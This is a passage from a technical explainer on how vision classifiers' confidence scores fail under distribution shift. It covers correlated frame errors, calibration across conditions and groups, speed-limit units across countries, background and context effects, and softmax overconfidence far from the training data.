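A score combined across frames goes wrong in the same way. With a base rate of 50%, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, so three such frames give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, or a probability of 0.999. Multiplying is correct only if the frames are independent given the true class. If a sticker on the sign affects every frame in the same way, the second and third frames add no information and the probability is still 0.90.

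This is why it is less reassuring than it sounds that the detector had to miss the stopped car in the earlier scenario 14 times before a crash. If each miss had a 10% chance and the misses were independent, 14 in a row would happen once in a hundred trillion tries. But a detector that takes this car for background will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, because the picture has barely changed. A second camera helps little if both are behind the same dirty windscreen. A radar helps more, to the extent that its errors have different causes.

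### More varied data

Collecting pictures from more places and in more kinds of weather helps, but a score that is accurate over the pooled pictures may still be inaccurate in a particular condition. Suppose a car's camera takes 80% of its frames by day and 20% at night. The classifier gives every answer a score of 0.90, and it is right 95% of the time by day and 70% at night. Overall it is right in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90 of cases, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But at night 30% of its answers are wrong, three times the 10% that the score implies.

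If a right action gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9, as before, each daytime action gains half a unit on average and each night action loses 2. With four times as many frames by day, the gains and losses cancel. The system would do better to act only by day, but it can't learn this from a score that is 0.90 for both day and night frames.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer, but the group may combine some patients who all have it with others of whom only 20% do. The error from giving both kinds of patient the same score is called grouping loss. The team developed a way to estimate a lower bound on this loss and found it in modern vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

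The car's classifier should give a score of 0.95 by day and 0.70 at night. As Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) note in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, a classifier calibrated in each of several environments is also calibrated on any mixture of them. In a northern winter with 60% of frames at night, accuracy would fall to 0.80, and so would the average score. This is the best argument for varied data, provided that developers check calibration in each condition separately.

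Multicalibration extends this idea to a large number of groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it out of concern for fairness, for example so that a bank's software wouldn't give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. Applied to a classifier's confidence score $f(x)$, it requires that for every group $S$ in a chosen family $\mathcal{C}$ and every score $v$,

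$$\bigl|\,P(\text{answer is right} \mid x \in S,\ f(x) = v) - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

apart from a small fraction of cases in each group. Here $\alpha$ is the error that the designer will tolerate. Groups may overlap, so a designer can include night, rain and rainy nights.

The algorithm starts with any set of scores, looks for a group and a score that violate the condition, corrects those predictions and repeats until it finds no more violations. The number of labelled examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so covering twice as many groups takes few extra examples. Greater precision takes many more, since halving $\alpha$ multiplies the bound on the number of examples by about 45. The loss of accuracy is small, because the average squared error can exceed that of the best available predictor by at most $6\alpha$.

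Multicalibration requires someone to choose a family of groups, and it covers only groups that are reasonably large and that a computation can pick out from the data. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a way to find badly calibrated groups without naming any in advance. The method trains a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the difference between outcome and confidence over each neighbourhood. In an artificial dataset with one overconfident, one underconfident and one accurate cluster, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method recovered the hidden pattern with a correlation of 0.95.

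They then tested 12 language models on four sets of text questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than over the whole test set, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling reduced the overall error but often made scores worse in regions where they had been accurate. Fitting a separate correction to each region avoided this. The experiments used only text, so they don't show how common such regions are in vision.

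All of these methods need labelled examples of the conditions in question. A car maker that has never collected pictures in a sandstorm can't calibrate its system for sandstorms, however many other groups it includes.

### Features with a stable meaning

A classifier that used only features with the same meaning everywhere would not need pictures of every condition. Wald and colleagues give the example of lung cancer, where the signs of an infection on a chest X-ray look the same in every hospital but the marks that technicians add may not. A feature is *spurious* if its relation to the label changes from one environment to another.

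They argue that calibration can expose such features. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals. If 90% are ill in both, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that it relies on stable features.

They prove a stronger result for a simple case, in which the features follow normal distributions and the classifier is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the features. If such a classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features, then, barring exceptional coincidences, its weights on those features must be zero. It is then calibrated in every environment of this kind, including new ones.

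The team also tried training real networks to be calibrated in each environment. On satellite pictures of land use, accuracy in the worst new region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. On tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data, it rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. The gains are large, but the satellite classifier was still wrong more than half the time in that region. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the confidence scores were calibrated in the new places. Wald and colleagues describe their proofs as a motivation for the method rather than a full justification, because the proofs cover only linear models and unlimited data.

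Their theory also assumes that the environment never affects the label directly, and the proof for classifiers assumes that each class's frequency is the same in every environment. The launcher example breaks the second assumption because its base rate changes. The feature's likelihood ratio stays at 9, but the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.16, so a stable feature doesn't guarantee a stable confidence score.

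*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) shows that labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one are generally not enough to identify the stable features. In its example, the data are consistent with two possible new settings that differ only in their labels. The right feature to use is different in each, and no amount of unlabelled data reveals which setting is the real one.

Forcing features to look alike in every group can make calibration worse. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested a method that does this for demographic groups with different base rates. On one dataset, the calibration slope of the low-rate group fell from 0.96 to 0.06. A slope of 1 means that a rise in the predicted log odds matches an equal rise in the true log odds, so after the change a higher score in that group reflected almost no rise in the true odds.

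### Larger models

Newer and larger models are often better calibrated on standard tests, and a capable model can detect darkness or fog in a picture and lower its score. But it can't estimate how common launchers are in the area from a picture of one.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the Bayes-optimal rule, the best possible classifier for the original data, gives probabilities that need correcting once class frequencies change. A larger model can at most approach that rule, so increasing a model's size does not remove the need for a correction.

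In a recent example, Claude Fable 5 mistook 22.7% of the real photographs in the portrait test for AI-made ones. If its error rates held on a website where 2% of portraits are AI-made, only about 8% of its "AI-made" answers would be right, and its confidence would be far too high.

Larger models may also be calibrated less evenly across kinds of question, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in several of the model families they tested. They suggest this may be because abilities grow faster in some subjects than in others, but they did not test this explanation.

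### One picture with two meanings

In the cases so far, a larger model or better data could in principle have revealed the difference. A speed limit sign shows that this isn't always possible. The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, in the text published by Riigi Teataja, Estonia's official gazette, provides that the number on the sign is in the unit "most commonly used" for vehicle speeds in that country. Countries may add "Km" or "m" but don't have to. A plain "50" in a red circle therefore means 50 kilometres per hour in France and 50 miles per hour, about 80 kilometres per hour, in Britain.

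A car trained in Britain learns to read this sign as a limit of 50 miles per hour. If it crosses to France and its camera records exactly the same image, the network computes the same logits and the same score of, say, 0.99. But the answer is now wrong, and the car drives about 30 kilometres per hour too fast. This is concept shift, as defined earlier, because the correct label has changed while the image has stayed the same.

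A runtime monitor, a component that judges whether the score can be relied on, cannot tell the two cases apart if its only input is the pixels. The pixels are the same in both countries, so the monitor must behave in the same way in both. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong in Britain, and if it doesn't, it is wrong in France. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if the monitor raises an alarm with probability $a$, its chance of a false alarm in Britain is $a$ and its chance of missing the failure in France is $1 - a$, which always add up to 1. A larger network or more training pictures would not change this, because the two cases differ only in something outside the picture.

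Carmakers already get the unit from sources other than the camera. Opel warns in the manual for its Movano van that the camera system can read the number on a sign but can't recognise the country's unit, so the driver or the navigation system has to supply it. Kia warns on the *Displaying speed limit* page of its owner's manual that its speed limit assistant may not operate properly if the driver's setting differs from the unit used in the country. According to the same page, the display shows dashes when the system can't recognise a limit. The driver can see that failure at once, whereas a wrong unit gives an ordinary-looking number. Ireland, which shares a land border with the United Kingdom, solves the problem by printing "km/h" under the number on its signs.

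A monitor that looks at many pictures instead of one can be useful. Over a few minutes of driving in France, it could identify the country from traffic on the right and signs in French. But this works because the change of meaning comes with changes that the camera can see, which is not guaranteed in general.

The launcher example shows what can go wrong even with an unlimited number of pictures. Simplify it so that every picture either looks like a launcher or doesn't, that 90% of launchers look like launchers and that 10% of everything else does too. In training, half of all pictures look like launchers. In use, the share drops to 11.6%. Two explanations fit this figure:

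| | Launchers became rare (2% of pictures) | Launcher-like pictures became rare, but mean the same |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures that look like launchers | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Share of those that are launchers | 16% | 90% |

The pictures would be the same in both cases, so counting more of them won't help the monitor determine whether a score of 0.90 is accurate. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that unlabelled pictures can be used to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new setting only if the assumptions about the change are strong enough to determine the correct labels there. They give a similar example, in which a method that estimates accuracy correctly when the images change must be wrong when the class frequencies change, and vice versa.

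Unlabelled pictures are still useful despite this result. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that estimates accuracy from the share of scores above a threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a wide range of real and artificial changes. The method works when the changes fit its implicit assumption, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on other changes.

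*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to systems that return a list of possible labels instead of one. Two new settings can produce identical unlabelled data yet require different lists, so a rule that is safe in both must return longer lists than necessary in one of them. Guarantees become possible again if engineers can justify an assumption about how the old and new settings are related, for instance that only class frequencies have changed. Otherwise someone has to label a sample of pictures from the new setting.

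## How the surroundings of an object affect recognition

A blurred shape on a road is probably a car, so using the road as a clue can help a vision system recognize it. Relying on surroundings can also lead the system to mistake a cow on a beach for a dog. Whether surroundings help or mislead depends on whether objects appear in the same kinds of places when the system is used as they did in the training pictures. Confidence scores rest partly on the assumption that they do.

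### When surroundings are good evidence

Suppose a classifier has to choose between "car" and "boat", which are equally common, and the shape is too blurred to favour either. In the training pictures, 40% of the cars and 1% of the boats are on a road. If the blurred shape is on a road, the odds that it is a car are therefore 40 to 1, and the right score for "car" is 0.98.

In a harbour town at the start of the sailing season, owners tow their boats, and 10% of the boats are on a road. A road is now only four times as common around a car as around a boat, so the correct score for "car" on the same picture is 0.80. A classifier trained on the earlier pictures still gives 0.98, so it is wrong on such pictures about eight times as often as its score implies.

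For any two classes $A$ and $B$, the calculation is

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{picture})}{P(B \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{look} \mid A)}{P(\text{look} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(\text{surroundings} \mid A)}{P(\text{surroundings} \mid B)}$$

This factorization treats an object's appearance and its surroundings as independent once the class is known, which is only roughly true. The last factor is the contribution of the surroundings, and using it is sound inference if it has the same value in deployment as in training. If the value differs, the classifier is relying on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training images because of a link that does not hold elsewhere.

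Surroundings should matter most for small, blurred or half-hidden objects. If the shape had been clear enough to favour a boat by 1,000 to 1, the road would only have cut the odds to 25 to 1, and the answer would still have been "boat". But a neural network doesn't work through this formula and may give the background too much weight. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) notes that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often fill most of the picture, which makes them easy to learn.

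Psychologists studied the effect in people long before engineers measured it in machines. In 1982 Irving Biederman and colleagues reported that people who saw a drawing of a scene for a fraction of a second were worse at spotting an object drawn unrealistically, such as one floating in the air or the wrong size.

### Moved objects and swapped backgrounds

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial recognition service, Clarifai, on pictures of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For one picture of a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all with scores of at least 0.97. For another, the closest label was "mammal", at 0.96. The labels mostly described the scene correctly and had high scores,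 but "cow" was missing, so software that looked for low scores would not have detected the error.

To measure the effect, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at those places and from nine new places in the same region with the same species. Its error rate was 19.1% at the familiar places and 41.0% at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Removing most of the background cut both error rates by more than half, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new places. Lighting and camera type also differed between places, so the background is probably not the whole explanation.

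A camera trap takes pictures in bursts. When the researchers in the same experiment kept only the most confident answer from each burst, the error rate on cropped animals at new places fell from 19.6% to 15.8%. The confidence scores therefore seem to have helped tell right answers from wrong ones even at new places, although part of the drop may come from counting bursts instead of pictures. This result tests only the ranking of the scores, not their calibration. Researchers still use these pictures, for example to test *WildIng* (2026), a method for recognising wildlife in new regions.

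*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) reports an experiment in which a random object was cut out of one photograph and pasted into another at various positions, to see how a detector's confident detections changed. Even one of the strongest detectors of the time often missed an elephant pasted into a living room. The experiment used confidence only as a cut-off for which detections to count. Pasting also creates odd edges, lighting and sizes, so a missed elephant doesn't prove that the living room caused the miss.

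*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced the *background gap*, the drop in a classifier's accuracy when objects are pasted onto backgrounds from a random class instead of backgrounds from other pictures of the same class. Both sets of images contain pasting errors, so the gap isolates the effect of the background. The paper also found that classifiers could often identify the class from the background alone.

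In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including vision-language models. When they erased the object and filled in the hole, six representative models still named its class in 13.3% of pictures, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. They also pasted objects onto backgrounds that were less and less related to them. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points from the best match to the worst, steadily and with no sudden drop. The trend remained after they corrected for the size, position and pasted edges of the objects.

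"Related" here means that image classifiers represent two classes in similar ways. The curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues measured relatedness through language or a dictionary of concepts. For some backgrounds, mostly human-made scenes, accuracy instead rose as the mismatch grew.

The team also examined the internals of one Vision Transformer. In some failures, many image patches indicated the right object but the final answer followed the background. Choosing the answer from the patches instead gained up to 5.7 points, though the team measured this on the same pictures it had used to develop the method. Most of the decline came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object, and no later step can recover those.

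### People make the same mistakes

Comparing models with people helps show how much of this is a defect. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) placed objects in virtual apartments, where they could lift a mug into the air, put a microwave in a bathroom or enlarge a chair without changing anything else. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and typed the name of the marked object. Normal surroundings helped them, especially with small objects. Small objects floating in an unlikely place were harder to name than the same objects on a plain background. Enlarging an object, which should make it easier to recognise, made people less accurate if the rest of the room stayed the same size.

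The team also tested models on photographs with pasted objects, using results for people from an earlier study. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly:

| | Smallest objects: normal surroundings | Minimal surroundings | Mismatched surroundings | Largest objects: normal surroundings | Minimal surroundings | Mismatched surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 59.0 |
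| CRTNet (object and surroundings) | 50.2 | 17.4 | 10.6 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 66.4 |
| DenseNet (object only) | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 63.5 |

DenseNet receives little more than the object itself, so its accuracy on the smallest objects hardly depends on the surroundings. Without context, however, it recognises only 13% of them, while people recognise 56%. The two models that use context lose far more accuracy when the surroundings are misleading, but even then they score at most about five percentage points below DenseNet on the smallest objects.

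CRTNet, the team's own model, uses a confidence score to decide how much the surroundings should count. It makes one prediction from the object alone, $y_t$, and another from the object and its surroundings together, $y_{t,c}$. It also estimates its confidence $p$ in the first, and its final answer is

$$y = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the prediction that includes the surroundings gets a weight of 0.1, while for a blurred object with $p = 0.2$ it gets 0.8. This resembles the earlier formula in that a clear view of the object outweighs the scene. But $p$ is a learned score and can be wrong in new conditions, and the experiments measure the accuracy of the final answers, not the calibration of $p$.

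### Large vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from far more varied pictures than these classifiers did, but those pictures still show more trains in stations than in offices. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORIC-Bench, a test with 2,000 questions such as "is there a train in the picture?" about 1,000 everyday photographs. Half the questions are about objects that are present but unexpected. To find them, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a picture, without the picture, and kept the smaller objects that it did not expect to be there. The other half are about absent objects that fit the scene, such as a ball on a baseball field. The researchers chose these with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

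GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects and wrongly reported 11% of the absent ones as present. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a detector that searches for whatever object a text names, missed only 8% but reported 45% of the absent objects as present. In a smaller trial with 50 questions, Li and colleagues kept the same pictures and changed only the object each question asked about. GPT-5's score on a measure that combines precision and recall fell from 100 to 61, while random answers would score about 50.

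The choice of questions affects these numbers. The unexpected objects came from the smaller half of the objects in each picture, and small objects are harder to see anyway. Size can't explain everything, because GPT-5 found 94% of large objects in an ordinary test and 84% in this one. GPT-5 may also be at a disadvantage because its own judgments determined which objects counted as unexpected.

Li and colleagues describe models as confidently denying that an unexpected object is there. But their main results count yes and no answers, which can't show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong. If they were, a person could check the low-confidence answers.

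*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents SpuriVerse, a test that covers a wider range of misleading clues. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and a model answers that it is raining. In another, a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where a misleading clue seemed to be the cause. They confirmed this by generating new pictures with and without the clue. This left 124 kinds of clue, each with one real picture and ten generated ones.

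On the real pictures, none of 15 models got more than 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These scores exaggerate the models' weakness, because the test consists of questions that a strong model had already failed. On the generated pictures, which give a fairer comparison, OpenAI's o3 got 50.0% right, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. SpuriVerse, like ORIC-Bench, reports accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models' confidence fell too. Both tests cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Some models from mid-2026 were much better calibrated on portraits, but that is weak evidence about their calibration on objects in unusual surroundings, such as an umbrella in sunshine.

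Further training reduces some of these errors more than others. Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 600 questions like those in ORIC-Bench, rewarding right answers. The rate at which it reported absent objects fell from 15% to 10%, but the rate at which it missed unexpected objects fell only from 25% to 24%. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on generated pictures with misleading clues. Its accuracy on kinds of clue not included in the training rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%. The training may have taught the model to avoid the obvious answer, which is usually right. When ordinary questions were mixed into the training, accuracy was 65% on the new kinds of clue and 74% on ordinary questions.

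### Disagreement between object and scene as a warning

A system can also look for objects that don't fit, and treat them as a sign that its answer may be unreliable. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, do this by predicting each object's label twice, once with the help of the other objects and once without:

1. A detector draws a box around each object in the picture.
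2. The system builds a graph in which every box is a node and edges link the boxes, so that information can pass between them.
3. One network predicts the label of each node from its visual features and those of its neighbours. Another predicts it from the labels, positions and sizes of the neighbours. Training alternates between the two until their predictions match, using ordinary photographs in which the objects fit their surroundings.
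4. A separate classifier labels each box from its contents alone.
5. The system compares the two sets of softmax outputs for each box and raises a warning if they differ by more than a threshold.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $p_k$ as the score for class $k$ from the box alone and $q_k$ as the score with context,

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose the classes are elephant, sofa and dog, and the scores based on a living room background are 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29. A box that looks like an elephant gets 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 without the background, which gives $D \approx 4.2$. A box that looks like a sofa gets 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, which gives $D \approx 0.14$. Any threshold between these two values of $D$ flags the elephant and accepts the sofa.

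Acharya and colleagues tested a system that warns of objects that don't fit their surroundings, using about 106,000 photographs into which they had pasted misplaced or oversized objects. They measured AUROC, here the probability that the system gives a misplaced object a larger warning value than an ordinary one. AUROC was 0.98 when the system received the correct boxes and labels, 0.90 when it had to work out the labels, and 0.77 when it also had to find the boxes, as it would in a car. On Bomatter and colleagues' virtual apartments, AUROC was 0.71 with correct boxes and labels and 0.59 with correct boxes alone.

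The researchers also tried using low softmax confidence to detect misplaced objects. Its AUROC was 0.043, far worse than chance, because misplaced objects almost always got higher confidence than ordinary ones. Acharya and colleagues explain that the objects were familiar from training and only their location was strange. The pasting may also have raised confidence, because the researchers enlarged the object to between two and five times its usual size in about a third of the pictures.

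The weakness of the method is that a large difference between the two predictions can mean either that the label is wrong or that the label is right and the scene is unusual, and the size of the difference doesn't show which. This matters for a car because the dangerous objects are often the ones that don't belong, such as a cow on a motorway, a mattress in the fast lane or a child between parked lorries. A system that treats disagreement between the predictions as a detection error would discard these objects.

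Suppose that the contents of a box favour "cow" over a false alarm by 9 to 1, and that motorways are a thousand times as common around false alarms as around real cows. The combined odds are 9 to 1,000, or a probability of 0.9%. The calculation may be sound, but the car should still brake if hitting a cow is more than about 111 times as bad as braking for nothing. So the system should pass the box on with a warning instead of dropping it, and ideally check it with a radar.

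The method also misses errors that fit the scene. If a classifier mistakes a lorry for a van, the two predictions still agree because both vehicles are plausible on a road.

### Remedies and what they cost

Hiding the background is the simplest remedy, but it can help one model and hurt another. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) replaced everything around an object with grey and asked two models to pick the object's name from eight options. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, while that of InternVL, which had been making good use of the background, fell from 91% to 76%.

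Background swapping changes the training pictures instead. The usual test is Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto water or land. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds have the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer report that a network with standard training was right 93.6% of the time overall but 74.9% of the time in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they removed the 240 mismatched pictures from training, accuracy in the worst combination fell to 33.4%. Their method then works in three steps:

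1. People mark which patches belong to the bird in 287 pictures, and a small network learns from these to separate bird from background in all the others.
2. An image generator fills the hole that the bird leaves.
3. During training, the software pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background, so the background no longer predicts the class.

Swapping backgrounds raised accuracy in the worst combination of bird and background from 33.4% to about 92%, without using any real pictures of mismatched birds. The next-best method reached 79.1% and needed exact outlines of every bird. Swapping requires marking the birds, and accuracy fell sharply when the marking was too tight and left out parts of the bird. It also produces some absurd pictures, because the software doesn't check whether a bird could stand where it is placed. Swapping didn't help in an easy test with dog breeds, where the training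 pictures already included some shared backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst group was 88.9% with swapping and 89.1% with standard training.

A network that has learned to ignore backgrounds also fails to recognize a blurred car that it could have identified from the road around it. Waterbirds can't measure this drop in accuracy because it is designed to test recognition against mismatched backgrounds, but DenseNet's results on small objects suggest that the drop could be large for distant pedestrians.

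Two methods from 2026 leave the training alone and change the network's internal features while it runs. Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, average the features of several pictures that share a context, such as beaches, to get a context vector $c$. For a new picture with features $h$, they compute

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(c - h)$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the features towards the context and a negative one moves them away. A standard network confidently labelled an image of a cow on a beach "French bulldog". Adding the farm context produced the correct label, "ox", but only within a narrow range of strengths and with low confidence. Higher strengths produced "barn". Removing the beach context at the same time widened the range and raised the confidence. Adding a city context never produced the correct label.

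The method raised average accuracy by up to about 10% on the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, with a network trained at a single location. Removing the new context alone gave small but fairly safe gains, while adding the old context alone often made results worse, because the best strength varies from picture to picture. Using the method requires knowing which context the network learned in and which one it is now in, and someone has to tune the strengths on a validation set. The higher confidence on the cow is also weak evidence, because it depends on the strength the researchers chose, and other strengths gave a different label.

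Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, remove background information more selectively. They break a Vision Transformer's internal activity into several thousand concepts and find which ones it uses for birds on water and which for birds on land. The concepts common to both should describe the birds, so they replace the rest with their average values. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% on waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% on landbirds on land. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the improvement depended on which concepts were removed.

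The benefit of this correction depends on where the system is used. On land, it raises accuracy on waterbirds by 23 points and lowers accuracy on landbirds by 3, so it improves overall accuracy only if waterbirds make up more than about 12% of the birds there. In the Waterbirds training pictures, they make up 1.6% of the birds on land. With that mix, the correction would lower accuracy on land by about 2.6 points, because a land background is still good evidence that a bird is a landbird.

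## Why networks stay confident on unfamiliar images

The background experiments used familiar objects in unusual places, but confidence can also stay high when the objects are new. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a classifier to recognise gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59. For younger and older people, its answers with at least 99% confidence were wrong 12 times as often as for people in the training age range.

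### What the softmax measures

The softmax only compares the listed classes with each other, so a high score needn't mean that any of them fits. The score depends on the differences between the classes' logits. Suppose, for example, that a network reduces each picture to a single number $x$, and that its logits are $2x$ for "lorry" and $x$ for "bus". The difference is $x$, so the boundary between the two answers is at $x = 0$, where each class gets 0.5. Suppose also that the lorries in the training data all lie near $x = 1$ and the buses near $x = -1$.

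A typical lorry, at $x = 1$, gets a confidence of 0.73. A picture at $x = 10$ is unlike anything in the training data, yet it gets 0.99995. The score grows with distance from the boundary, whether or not any training pictures are nearby.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) explain in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that low confidence reveals an unfamiliar picture only if the picture lands closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all of the training pictures do. A score based on the density of the training pictures would flag the unfamiliar picture anywhere outside their clusters. Adding a "none of these" class helps only partly, because developers can train it only on the kinds of pictures they think of.

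### Why training favours large logits

With two classes, if the correct class's score is higher by $d$, the log loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$. That is 0.31 for a lead of 1, 0.13 for a lead of 2 and 0.00005 for a lead of 10. The loss never reaches zero, and a larger lead always lowers it. Guo and colleagues use this to explain overconfidence. In an idealised model of training, Pearce and colleagues find that the loss is lowest when each class forms a tight cluster, as far from the other classes as the penalty on large values allows.

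Larger logits narrow the zone of low confidence around the boundary. In the example, confidence is below 0.9 when $x$ is between −2.2 and 2.2. If training multiplies the logits by ten, to $20x$ and $10x$, that zone shrinks to between −0.22 and 0.22. Confidence for an odd-looking vehicle at $x = 0.3$ rises from 0.57 to 0.95. Training does not correct this, because no training picture lies at 0.3. Li and Hoiem also explain their confident errors by the fact that the loss controls a network's output only where there are training examples.

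### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the behaviour at $x = 10$ is general for a large family of networks. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. The proof then goes as follows:

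1. Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line.
2. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't come back to it. There are finitely many, so the line must eventually enter a region and stay there.
3. In that last region each logit changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit.
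4. The softmax output of that class, $k$, therefore approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Here $f_r$ is the logit of class $r$. The theorem requires piecewise linear units such as ReLUs, inputs that can grow without limit, and no region in which two classes have logits with identical slopes. Hein and colleagues consider the last condition very weak. The theorem holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes' logits tie for the fastest growth. It doesn't cover Vision Transformers, which use other units and rescale their features inside the network.

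Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect. With a temperature of 2, the network in the example reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at $x = 20$ instead of $x = 10$.

Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for a network trained on photographs of house numbers.

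A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes less confident far from its training data because it computes its logits from how close an input is to stored training examples. If the logits are $3e^{-(x-1)^2}$ for "lorry" and $3e^{-(x+1)^2}$ for "bus", the confidence is 0.95 at $x = 1$ and 0.50 at $x = 10$, where both logits are almost zero. Hein and colleagues described getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

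### Fog and darkness

This theorem doesn't explain confident mistakes on a foggy road. Pixel values are bounded between black and white, so $\alpha$ can't grow without limit, as Hein and colleagues point out. Darkening a picture multiplies its pixel values by a number below 1, whereas the proof scales them up, and fog pulls them towards a pale grey. Darkened and foggy pictures both stay fairly close to ordinary photographs.

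The theorem also has some relevance to real images. When Hein and colleagues clipped their stretched noise to the valid range of pixel values, each of four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images, though no working camera produces pictures like these.

The proposed remedy was to retrain the networks to give every class the same score on noise images and on the most misleading images close to them. This lowered confidence on images far from the training data but not on unfamiliar images close to it. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. It stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show other things.

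Pearce and colleagues offer a better explanation for the nearby cases. A deep network keeps the features that separate its training classes and discards the rest. This usually makes confidence lower on unfamiliar pictures, which tend to lack those features. The network's last layers then respond weakly, which lowers confidence as a higher temperature would. In the tests they surveyed, plain softmax confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99. AUROC here is the chance that a familiar picture gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar pictures typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

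The filter fails when an unfamiliar picture produces the same features as a familiar one. If fog hides a lorry's cab and leaves something shaped like a bus, the last layer receives the features of a bus, and no calculation on those features can tell it from a real bus. In the experiments by Pearce and colleagues, this overlap caused more of the failures than extrapolation did. Networks pretrained on a larger set of images had less overlap.

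### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. Suppose fog hides so much of a vehicle that half of similar pictures show lorries and half show buses. A network trained on plenty of foggy pictures should give each class a probability of 0.5, and training it on more pictures wouldn't change that.

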